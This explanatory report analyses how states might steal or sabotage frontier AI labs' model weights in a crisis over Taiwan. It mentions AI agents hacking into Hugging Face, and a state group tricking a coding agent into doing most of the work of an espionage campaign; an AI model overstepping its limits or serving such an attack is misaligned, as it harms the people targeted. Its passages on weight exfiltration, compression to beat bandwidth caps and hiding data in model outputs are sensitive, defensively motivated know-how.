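# State espionage and sabotage against frontier AI labs in a great-power crisis

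## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual Western examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are two of their Chinese rivals. Governments have come to see such models as a source of military and economic power, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to steal from the labs and foreign militaries a reason to stop the labs' work. These motives exist in ordinary years, but they may become much stronger in a great-power crisis, a confrontation in which major states think they could soon be at war with each other.

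Suppose that China begins a blockade of Taiwan while an American lab is halfway through training its strongest model. Chinese forces have practiced for a blockade. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed Taiwanese security official, that in early November 2026 China's military and coast guard at one point massed more than 100 vessels around Taiwan and in the western Pacific. According to the official, the unannounced exercise included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. Chinese doctrinal writing includes a "joint blockade campaign" among its five types of joint campaign, according to *Lights Out?* (2025), the launch of a wargaming study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. From the study's 26 wargames, Cancian and Heginbotham conclude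 that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

Beijing could want several things from the lab at that moment, most obviously a copy of the model. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so a thief gets most of the benefit while avoiding most of the expense. The model in this case is unfinished, but labs save copies during training, and the latest copy may already be better than any model on public sale. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the real danger to the United States is the theft of unreleased models like this one. Beijing could also want the lab's methods, so that Chinese companies can train something comparable. Or it could want only to keep the Americans from having the model until the fight over Taiwan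 is over.

The attacking state would also have a choice of targets. It could break into the lab's networks from abroad, or bribe, threaten or plant an employee. It could work through suppliers, since a data center contains equipment from many companies, some of them Chinese. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a prediction by the firm Gladstone AI that China would probably delay shipments of repair parts after an attack. The attacker could also send people into the building or, if they couldn't get in, might still be able to cut off its electricity.

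### What a state could steal or break

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the restrictions that the lab puts on its customers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would target the weights first. They condense all the expensive inputs (chips, data and research) into one set of files. Besides computing power, using those files requires only knowledge of the model's architecture (its internal layout), which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

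Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how, such as a new way of cleaning training data, that make training or running models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, calls them "algorithmic insights" and contrasts them with model weights, which give a thief a working capability at once. The difference matters a good deal in a crisis, because a stolen method only enables the thief to build a capability, perhaps over several generations of models, and only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers.

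Espionage means secretly taking information, in this case model weights or algorithmic secrets. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, disabling or corrupting a system, openly or in secret. Sabotage deprives the lab of something, whereas a lab whose model is stolen still has its own copy. The lab may never learn of the theft, and it may not notice sabotage either if the damage is subtle.

Security specialists divide their work into three aims, and the two kinds of attack fit them fairly well. The glossary entry NIST's *information security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the definitions:

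- **Confidentiality** means preserving authorized restrictions on who may see information. Theft breaks it.
- **Integrity** means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. A saboteur breaks it by altering a model's weights or its training data, so that the model makes mistakes or carries a hidden flaw.
- **Availability** means timely and reliable access to information and use of it. A saboteur breaks it by cutting the power to a data center or wrecking the machines inside.

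The fit is imperfect. Someone who deleted the only copy of a model's weights would break integrity and availability together.

Most of the terms used to describe a lab's security come from RAND. Its operational capacity scale ranks attackers from OC1, an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with roughly 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defenses by the attackers they should stop. An SL3 system, for example, should stop most OC3 attackers. Both scales concern theft. RAND's 2024 study excludes integrity and availability, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address them only where they affect confidentiality. A high security level therefore does not mean that a lab could keep training through an attack on its power supply.

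### From competition to war

How hard a state tries to act against frontier AI labs, and whether it prefers espionage or sabotage, depends on how close it is to war. It helps to distinguish peacetime competition, crisis, limited conflict and general war, although real confrontations shift gradually from one to another and the two sides may disagree about which one they are in.

In peacetime competition, a state wants gains it can make without serious consequences if the victim finds out. For example, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they responded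 with a public advisory and a list of countermeasures. Sabotage is not worth the risk at this stage, because it can expose access that took years to gain and might start a crisis that nobody wanted.

In a crisis, a state has less to lose from being caught, because relations are already bad and another round of expulsions or sanctions adds little. It also has less time, so an intelligence service that would have waited two years for a safe opportunity may take a risky one immediately. Destructive sabotage is still dangerous, however, because both governments may still hope to avoid war, and a visible attack on a data center on American soil could easily start one.

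In a limited conflict, the two sides keep the fighting within some boundary of place or means. If that boundary is drawn around Taiwan, a data center in Texas is far outside it. An attacker would have to weigh the military benefit of hitting the data center against the risk of retaliation at home, and might well prefer sabotage that it could deny. In a general war that boundary is gone, and open physical attack becomes thinkable. The value of different thefts also changes. Model weights that can be used immediately keep their value, but a training method that takes a year to produce results is of little use to a government that expects the war to end within months.

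A "blockade" could put the lab in more than one of these situations. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that the mildest blockade in the CSIS wargames was a coast guard operation to stop and search ships, and the harshest was an all-out military effort with missiles fired at American and Japanese bases. The mildest is a crisis, and the harshest is at least a limited conflict. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) treats a quarantine or blockade, and the sabotage of undersea cables, as gray-zone scenarios, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Some sabotage of infrastructure could therefore come quite early.

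In this argument, a great-power crisis extends up to and includes the outbreak of war. Wartime effort is what a state commits to an operation that is among its few highest priorities, when exposure no longer deters it much. A state can make a wartime effort before any fighting starts.

### The five premises

1. In a crisis, a state will put more effort into operations against a rival's frontier labs than it does in peacetime.
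2. A crisis raises the value of stolen weights and algorithmic secrets.
3. The state already has some of the access that it needs.
4. A crisis raises the value of disabling the rival's AI.
5. Labs have designed their security for less effort than this.

The conclusion is that security which is adequate in peacetime could fail at the time when failure costs most.

Parts of this argument have been made before. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) criticizes the leading labs for still operating like commercial technology companies when rival intelligence services already treat them as strategic sites. He adds that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build. Arnold, a political scientist, writes as an advocate of something close to military-grade governance for the riskiest models. One can accept all five premises and still reject that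 remedy as too expensive, or as likely to hinder the labs more than the thieves.

The premises about existing access and lab security are empirical. They depend on whether foreign services have footholds in the relevant networks, companies and power grids, and whether the labs' defenses would stop a top-priority state operation. Evidence is hard to get because successful spies keep their work secret, but some of it is fairly solid. RAND cites the US intelligence community's 2023 threat assessment for the view that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is the best-known case of prepositioning, which is gaining and keeping hidden access in peacetime to disrupt a system later. Other evidence is much weaker. The claim in the title of NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* (2026) rests on the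 confidence of one man, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, who told a podcast host that he was "90% sure" of it.

The premises about value are judgments about motive. How much a government values a stolen model in a crisis depends on what it thinks it could do with the model in the next few weeks. A government that expects the model to find flaws in the enemy's software will want it badly, while one that sees AI as a slow influence on economic growth has no particular reason to hurry because of a blockade. The same goes for disabling a rival's AI, though the value of doing so also depends on how long the rival is delayed. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a quantitative model of attacks on computing power, estimates that even extensive destruction would cause a delay of a handful of years. That may be too short for a state engaged in preventive sabotage, which aims to keep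 a rival from ever reaching a decisive lead, but a state in the middle of a blockade might need only a few weeks.

Historians can partly check the premise about effort by looking at whether states have spied and sabotaged more when war seemed close. But whether a particular government would do so against AI companies, in a confrontation unlike any on record, is again a judgment about what it wants and fears.

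The argument needs the premise about lab security. It needs only one of the two premises about value, because a state that wanted only to steal would be enough of a threat. In practice the two aims conflict, since a service that is secretly copying a model has good reason to keep the data center running, and a power cut may end its access. The premise about existing access matters mostly because an OC5 operation, as RAND defines it, takes years, and a crisis may last only weeks. If a state had to start from nothing on the first day of the blockade, extra effort might come too late to make much difference.

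The conclusion is also conditional. It includes no estimate of how likely a war over Taiwan is, and the word "could" does not specify how often the defenses would fail.

### The same argument in other directions

None of the five premises requires the attacker to be China or the victim to be an American company. The United States and its allies have capable intelligence services and, in a crisis, would have similar reasons to learn what Chinese developers can do and to slow them down. Chinese officials say openly that American AI worries them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cyber risks to his country, though he did not accuse anyone of having used them against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett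 and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which AI development is slow because countries threaten to sabotage their rivals' progress.

The two countries' incentives differ, however. Most Chinese companies release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and those models are about six months behind the best American ones. Anyone can download their weights, so an American service would be after unreleased models, methods and plans. 80,000 Hours also puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. At that ratio, an attack that destroyed a tenth of China's AI computing power would destroy only about 0.6 percent of America's if it took out the same amount there. In a crisis, then, Chinese services might have more to gain from theft, and American services from sabotage.

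## Whether states spy and sabotage more in a crisis

The first premise is that a state puts more effort into operations against a rival's frontier labs in a crisis than in peacetime. The public record contains no clear case of a great power doing this, or holding back from it, so the evidence has to come from other targets. Most of it comes from Russia's hacking of Ukraine, and a little from American wargames and counts of Chinese hacking. This section first explains why a crisis might change a state's effort, because some of the reasons suggest the state would do less.

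### A simple decision rule

Suppose an intelligence service is deciding whether to carry out one particular operation against one lab. Write *p* for the chance that the operation succeeds and *V* for what success is worth to the state. Write *c* for the marginal cost, which covers the staff time, tools and access that the operation uses up. Finally, *q* is the chance that the victim finds out who did it, and *E* is what the state suffers in that case. The state acts when

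p·V > c + q·E

All the numbers in the following example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | p | V | c | q | E | p·V | c + q·E | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Crisis | 0.2 | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Crisis, alerted defender | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Break-even |
| Crisis, alerted defender, fear of escalation | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | No |

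In peacetime, the state expects to gain 2 and lose 5 from attacking the lab, so it doesn't attack. A crisis triples the value of success and halves the harm from exposure, so the state attacks. But the lab also knows there is a crisis. If it tightens its defenses and halves the state's chance of success, the expected gain is only about equal to the expected loss. If the state also fears that exposure could start a war, attacking looks worse than it did in peacetime.

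In the second row, the crisis raises *V* and lowers *E*, and the change in *V* matters more. With *V* at 30 and *E* still at 8, the comparison is 6 against 5, and the state attacks. With *E* at 4 and *V* still at 10, it is 2 against 3, and the state does nothing. In this example, then, a smaller loss from exposure is not enough by itself to cause an attack, and the premise about effort depends on the premises about value. Fear of escalation, however, could stop the attack even if the defender does nothing. With *p* back at 0.2 and *E* at 12, the comparison is 6 against 7.

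The premise is about how much effort states make, but the rule only decides whether a given operation goes ahead. An intelligence service has many possible operations, each with its own numbers, so a general rise in *V* makes more of them worth running. It also justifies spending more on each one. For example, a larger team that raises the chance of success by 0.1 adds 1 to an operation's expected value in peacetime and 3 in the crisis.

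States spy and sabotage more in a crisis if the crisis raises the value of an operation by more than it raises the defender's alertness and the attacker's own fear. This can be true of some kinds of operation and not others.

### When using an access destroys it

Spying and sabotage often start from the same hidden foothold in the victim's network, and sabotage tends to reveal it. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* calls this a "use-lose" trade-off. Because hackers reuse their techniques, the discovery of one operation may also lead defenders to others.

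The marginal cost of sabotage, *c*, should include the intelligence that the state would lose. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a foothold in a lab would yield information worth 4 over the next year. This raises *c* from 1 to 5, and in the crisis of the second row the comparison becomes 6 against 7, so the service keeps spying and does not sabotage. If the service instead expects the lab to disconnect its networks within days, the foothold has perhaps 1 unit of information left in it. The comparison becomes 6 against 4, and sabotage is worthwhile. A state with a foothold can therefore have reason to hold off on sabotage early in a crisis but to carry it out as war approaches, when it expects to lose access soon.

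There is some evidence that states think this way. For *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) interviewed hackers and security experts about the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Some of them doubted that Moscow had seriously tried to disrupt Ukrainian networks. Those networks generally used Russian hardware and software, so Moscow could already listen in, and it might have lost a valuable source by attacking aggressively.

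In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) gives this motive little weight after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Russia attacked Ukrainian telecommunications with hacks and missiles throughout that year and made no visible effort to preserve them for its own use. Both accounts can be right, because Russia had much less reason to protect its sources in the second war than in the first.

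### Fear of escalation

Wargames are the main evidence on how leaders weigh escalation, since real leaders seldom explain why they held back. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six crisis games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused damage. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some worried that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war."

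In the sixth game, the leader of the American side took great risks and used cyberattacks early, against domestic and military targets, before a large conventional offensive. One player's temperament was enough to reverse the pattern, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other five games. The players were also all American. Schneider suggests that they may have shown restraint because the United States has highly exposed networks at home and enough conventional strength to do without hacking.

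A Chinese government might be less cautious. In crisis games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players generally tried military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones, but authoritarian regimes escalated to cyber measures 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for democracies.

In all six of Schneider's games, the American side suffered large cyberattacks, knew who was responsible, and chose not to retaliate. This should encourage attackers, because if real governments behave the same way, *E* is lower than a nervous attacker would assume.

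The defender has some influence over that number. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on a wargame called Tantalus, which 1,090 people played in 394 games. Each player chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change the choice before carrying it out. Threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as they stopped planned conventional attacks. But players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber operation, apparently because they thought hacking was inevitable. A government that never tells its rival how it would respond to an attack on a frontier lab may be making the same mistake.

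### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on February 24, 2022, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They broke into the part of the network that controlled customers' modems and used it to knock many of them offline. According to Bateman, several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. Some modems were still offline two weeks later.

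Ukraine's military and police were Viasat customers, but whether the attack hurt them is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" and later said that the military used Viasat only as a backup. Either way, Russia was willing to damage an American company's network on the day of the invasion because the Ukrainian military used it. An attacker could see a lab whose models support military operations in the same way.

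Russian hackers also released a burst of wipers, programs that delete a victim's data. Microsoft found that 22 organizations faced destructive attacks in the first week of the war. It detected about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. Even one a week is a lot by peacetime standards. The security firm Talos lists only eight important wiper incidents worldwide from 2012 to 2018.

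Bateman attributes the decline largely to a shortage of people and tools. Russia's cyber forces were too small for a war of that size, and they were slow to replace the tools they had used. Microsoft saw four new destructive programs in the first week and no new ones between early April and late June. This is the strongest evidence that *c* rises in wartime. The hackers who could break into a lab are probably also the ones the military wants to use against enemy communications and air defenses.

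The opening burst also needed planning well before the invasion. Some of the extra effort against a lab would likewise come before anyone outside the attacking government knew a crisis was near.

Other counts also show that Russian activity rose, though by very different amounts. Zhora said Moscow tripled its cyber operations against Ukraine from prewar levels. CSIS identified 47 Russian incidents between late November 2021 and early May 2022 and puts the increase at 75 percent. T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War* cites official Ukrainian figures of 1,350 registered incidents in 2021 and 2,194 in 2022, a rise of about 63 percent. By 2025 the figure was nearly 6,000. Better detection could account for part of that growth.

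More operations did not mean worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average severity of Russian operations fell from 3.18 before the invasion to 2.45 after it, according to The National Interest's *Digital Storm?*. An average can fall simply because many small incidents join a few large ones. If one multiplies the 75 percent rise in number by the lower average, total severity comes out about 35 percent higher than before. (That is a crude sum, since nobody knows whether two incidents rated 2 do as much harm as one rated 4.)

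CSIS goes further and reports a significant drop in operations meant to cause damage, which seems to conflict with the burst of wiper attacks. The sources may differ partly because they count different things. CSIS counts incidents that indicate a larger campaign, while Microsoft counts the organizations hit, so one campaign that wiped data at ten organizations could appear once in CSIS's tally and ten times in Microsoft's.

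### Whether hacking follows the fighting

If states hack harder when the stakes rise, one might expect hacking to rise and fall with the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov tested this for the earlier war in eastern Ukraine. They collected 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events from 2013 to early 2016, using only those that more than one source reported. They sorted these events into four daily series: violence by government forces, violence by rebels, and cyberattacks by hackers on each side.

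Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each day's figure in each of the four series from earlier figures in all four. The model also includes elections, ceasefires and holidays, which might affect both hacking and fighting. If cyberattacks responded to violence, a jump in violence should help predict more cyberattacks over the following days.

Cyberattacks by either side explained at most 2 percent of the variation in violence, and the two sides' hackers hardly reacted even to each other. Violence by one side did predict violence by the other. When rebel attacks jumped, government violence rose and peaked about two days later. After 30 days, changes in government operations explained 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

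This counts against the idea that a state increases and decreases its hacking to suit the fighting. It counts less against the premise, for two reasons. Most of the attacks were crude, flooding a website with traffic or defacing it, and volunteers carried out many of them. Kostyuk and Zhukov also left out several long espionage campaigns because their intensity did not vary over time, so the result concerns disruption, not spying. One espionage operation they mention, Armageddon, did follow events. It intensified before the first Minsk ceasefire agreement in September 2014 and then declined rapidly.

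There is evidence of closer coordination in the full-scale war. ESCU's *Cyber, Artillery, Propaganda* (2023), a Ukrainian study of Russian operations in 2022, reports precisely coordinated missile and cyber attacks on media and communication centers. It also describes cyberattacks on organizations that helped Ukraine with logistics and refugees. Bateman accepts that the opening attacks required coordination with the invasion but finds little sign that the GRU worked closely with ground troops afterward. Opening attacks are easier to coordinate because the attacker chooses the date.

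### Chinese hacking and Taiwan

The most recent figures on China, published by the security company Trellix on November 4, 2026, show that detected activity by Chinese state-aligned hackers fell by 41.4 percent from April to September. But Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that smaller movements in the data broadly coincided with Chinese military and maritime activity around Taiwan. For example, detections rose slightly from June to July, when China was expanding its coast guard operations around the island.

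Neither the large fall nor the small rise is strong evidence of how hard China was trying. A security company sees only what its own products and sources pick up. If hackers move to victims outside that view, or change the servers and tools by which the company recognizes them, detections fall while the hacking continues. An excellent campaign may also produce no detections, while a noisy and incompetent one may produce hundreds. The Chinese group Weaver Ant spent more than four years inside an Asian telecommunications company before anyone found it, and would have added nothing to a count like this one during that time.

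Trellix warns that the decline may reflect changes in targeting, infrastructure or visibility. The decline may also have started from an unusually high level, because Trellix's *The CyberThreat Report* (2026), published in April, described the previous six months as a time of sharp escalation in cyber threats generally. The rise in July fits the theory, but a single month is very weak evidence. Trend Micro, another security company, claims more boldly in its *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) that state hacking increasingly follows geopolitical events and military operations.

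By contrast, Taiwan's own figures rose over a longer period. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites government counts of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. These counts are also hard to interpret, because an automated scan can produce thousands of attempts with almost no effort. Lee describes the activity as industrial-scale espionage in which the hackers do not shut down any systems.

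Automation may also make the shortage of skilled operators less of a constraint. Lee reports that, according to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attack volume after giving reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. In another case, in July 2026, a system of up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government networks for four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Russia had to choose where to send its hackers in 2022, but a state that can give much of the routine work to AI agents may face an easier choice. Breaking into a well-defended lab would presumably still need its best people.

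### Espionage

The historical record supports fairly well the premise that states spy more in a crisis. Bateman judges that collecting intelligence was probably the main focus of Russia's wartime cyber operations in Ukraine. According to T4P, Ukrainian officials saw Russian hackers move gradually from destructive attacks toward spying and keeping a hidden presence in networks.

Russia's operations outside Ukraine are more relevant to frontier labs. Its cyber operations against Western targets held steady or increased after the invasion, even though it needed every skilled hacker for the war. Microsoft tracked Russian activity against known targets from late February to June 2022 and found that more than a third was directed outside Ukraine. One reason Bateman gives is that Russia needed technologies that sanctions and export controls had put out of its reach. If the Chinese government expected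 to lose access to American chips and AI models, it would have a similar need.

"Steady or increased" activity is well short of a surge, and the figures cover all kinds of Western targets together, without separating out technology companies or AI developers. The figures do show that a large war elsewhere does not necessarily draw a state's spies away from foreign technology. Espionage also avoids most of the consequences that deter sabotage, because a spy who stays hidden keeps the access and gives the victim nothing to retaliate against.

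### Sabotage

The record on sabotage differs between countries already in the war and those outside it. Ukraine suffered a burst of destructive attacks as the invasion began. Its Western allies were sending it weapons, but apart from spillover from the Viasat attack, they suffered no significant disruptive or destructive Russian cyberattacks until October 2022. That month, the GRU used ransomware, which locks up a victim's data, against two logistics and transport companies in Ukraine and one in Poland.

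If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States sent supplies without fighting, an American lab would be in much the same position as the Polish company. It might be attacked, but probably later and on a smaller scale than targets in Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organizers of a cyber exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting open conflict. Such attacks would use up some of China's access, but in Taiwan, where it most wanted results.

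If American and Chinese forces were already fighting, the lab would be closer to Ukraine's position in February 2022. The danger would be greatest in the first days, when the attacker still had its prepared tools and footholds. After the first days of its invasion, Russia came to rely on missiles, which did far more damage than hacking to almost every kind of target that both could reach. China could not easily do the same to a data center in Texas, which is much farther from its forces than Kyiv is from Russia's, so hacking and agents on the ground might stay important for longer.

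## Stealing model weights

A government that stole a frontier model's weights early in a blockade could be using them before the blockade ended, which isn't true of most stolen technology. Weights are therefore the easiest case for testing the premise that a crisis raises the value of theft. Their value to the thief depends largely on speed, because copying the file and getting it to run both take time, and free models improve in the meantime.

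### An expensive file that is cheap to copy

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. Two years of such growth from Gemini Ultra's cost would bring a frontier model to somewhere between $800 million and $2.5 billion. (This is an extrapolation, since labs rarely publish what a training run costs.)

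All that spending produces a few terabytes of numbers. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one or two bytes each, they take up 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Running a model is cheap compared with developing it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), so a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost under $5,000.

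A government that steals a model's weights can use the model, but to build the next one it would also need the data, the training software and people who know what to do when a training run goes badly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That is about right only for a government that wants to use the existing model.

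A lab that sells access to a model has to keep copies of the weights in many data centers, some of them rented, and the weights stay the same over millions of requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in a chip's memory, therefore treats serving a model to users as the high-risk phase. A model still in training is probably stored in fewer places, so the unreleased model that a government would most want in a crisis may be harder to steal.

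### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What it covers, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including zero-days (flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff out of passwords, guessing them or finding them exposed |
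| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Attacking the software and encryption that decide who may log in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that have no internet connection |
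| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Getting to the machines, by anything from a hidden device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through the companies that provide equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting staff |

RAND's researchers kept an attack vector on the list if they found evidence that somebody had used it, or if the experts they consulted said it was already in use or likely to be used. The variety of vectors makes defense harder, because a lab with excellent encryption can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

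Eight of the vectors are probably feasible for the best state services but not for criminals or other lesser attackers. The assessment is least certain about what those services can do, which matters most in a great-power crisis, because RAND's 32 interviewees agreed much less about their capabilities than about those of ordinary hackers.

RAND also scores how feasible each vector is, but the scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. A frontier lab should be harder to steal from, but a state in a crisis may try more than once. Repeated attempts take fewer resources than one might expect, because a state's intelligence services reuse their tools. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 67 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts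 aren't independent and the first one the lab notices will put it on guard.

### Getting the file out

A thief who reaches the weights still has to copy them out of the lab's network. Two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, and 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A lab that can hold outgoing traffic to the lower rate has about six months to notice the theft.

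Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, object that the thief doesn't have to send the file at full size. Ordinary compression must leave a model that runs fast, but a thief can accept a slow and costly repair afterward. They shrank a small open model to a sixteenth of its size, repaired it with extra training, and found that its accuracy on a standard exam had fallen by only 1.6 percent. They think compression of up to a hundredfold may be possible.

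They also model the risk of detection. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The last column below applies this formula to a 2-terabyte model, with an invented *p* of 1 percent.

| Size sent | Time at 100 megabits/s | Time at 1 megabit/s | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit/s |
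|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes (uncompressed) | 44 hours | 185 days | 16% |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 89% |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 98% |

The last row is speculative. The sixteenfold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model and gave it much less repair training, it scored 48.5 percent on the exam, where guessing gets 25 percent. Their case for a hundredfold rests on measurements suggesting that larger models compress better, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would recover from that much compression. The repair itself is not much of an obstacle, since for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

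A lab can physically limit outgoing traffic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, calls for hardware that caps the traffic leaving where the weights are stored, so that stealing them takes too long even if nobody detects the theft. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A cap of one megabit per second allows about 11 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for a research team reading text but far too little for a busy commercial service. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), traffic in and out of providers' data centers is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of a 300-gigabyte daily allowance would have all 2 terabytes of the weights in a week.

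Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the traffic as well as limiting it. A separate, trusted server recomputes what the model should have answered and flags answers that differ, because anyone who hides data in an answer has to change the answer. Computers don't reproduce a model's answers perfectly, so a patient thief could still hide a little data in the remaining uncertainty. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for a 1-terabyte model, the check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks.

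Most of these estimates assume that the thief wants to stay hidden, but a state making a wartime effort may not care if the lab discovers the theft after the copying is finished. Rinberg and colleagues also describe a very fast theft, in which many servers each leak a small part of the model before any human can react. A hardware cap protects against this better than an alarm does, but neither helps much against an employee who carries the weights out on a drive.

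### What a government could do with the weights

The best evidence on what theft would add concerns hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. One test had 41 tasks, each built on a recent flaw in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

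The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so a thief would get this performance but an ordinary customer would not. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, whoever holds the weights can also remove restrictions that the developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot see what the model is doing. Such restrictions can also obstruct legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models blocked its analysis.

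A state can sometimes use a rival's model without stealing it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service. The US government can also cut off this access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licenses before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

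In a crisis over Taiwan, the American government would have much stronger reasons to cut off Chinese users from American AI models. Once it did, a copy of a model's weights might be Beijing's only reliable way to keep using it. This is probably the clearest reason stolen weights would be more valuable in a crisis.

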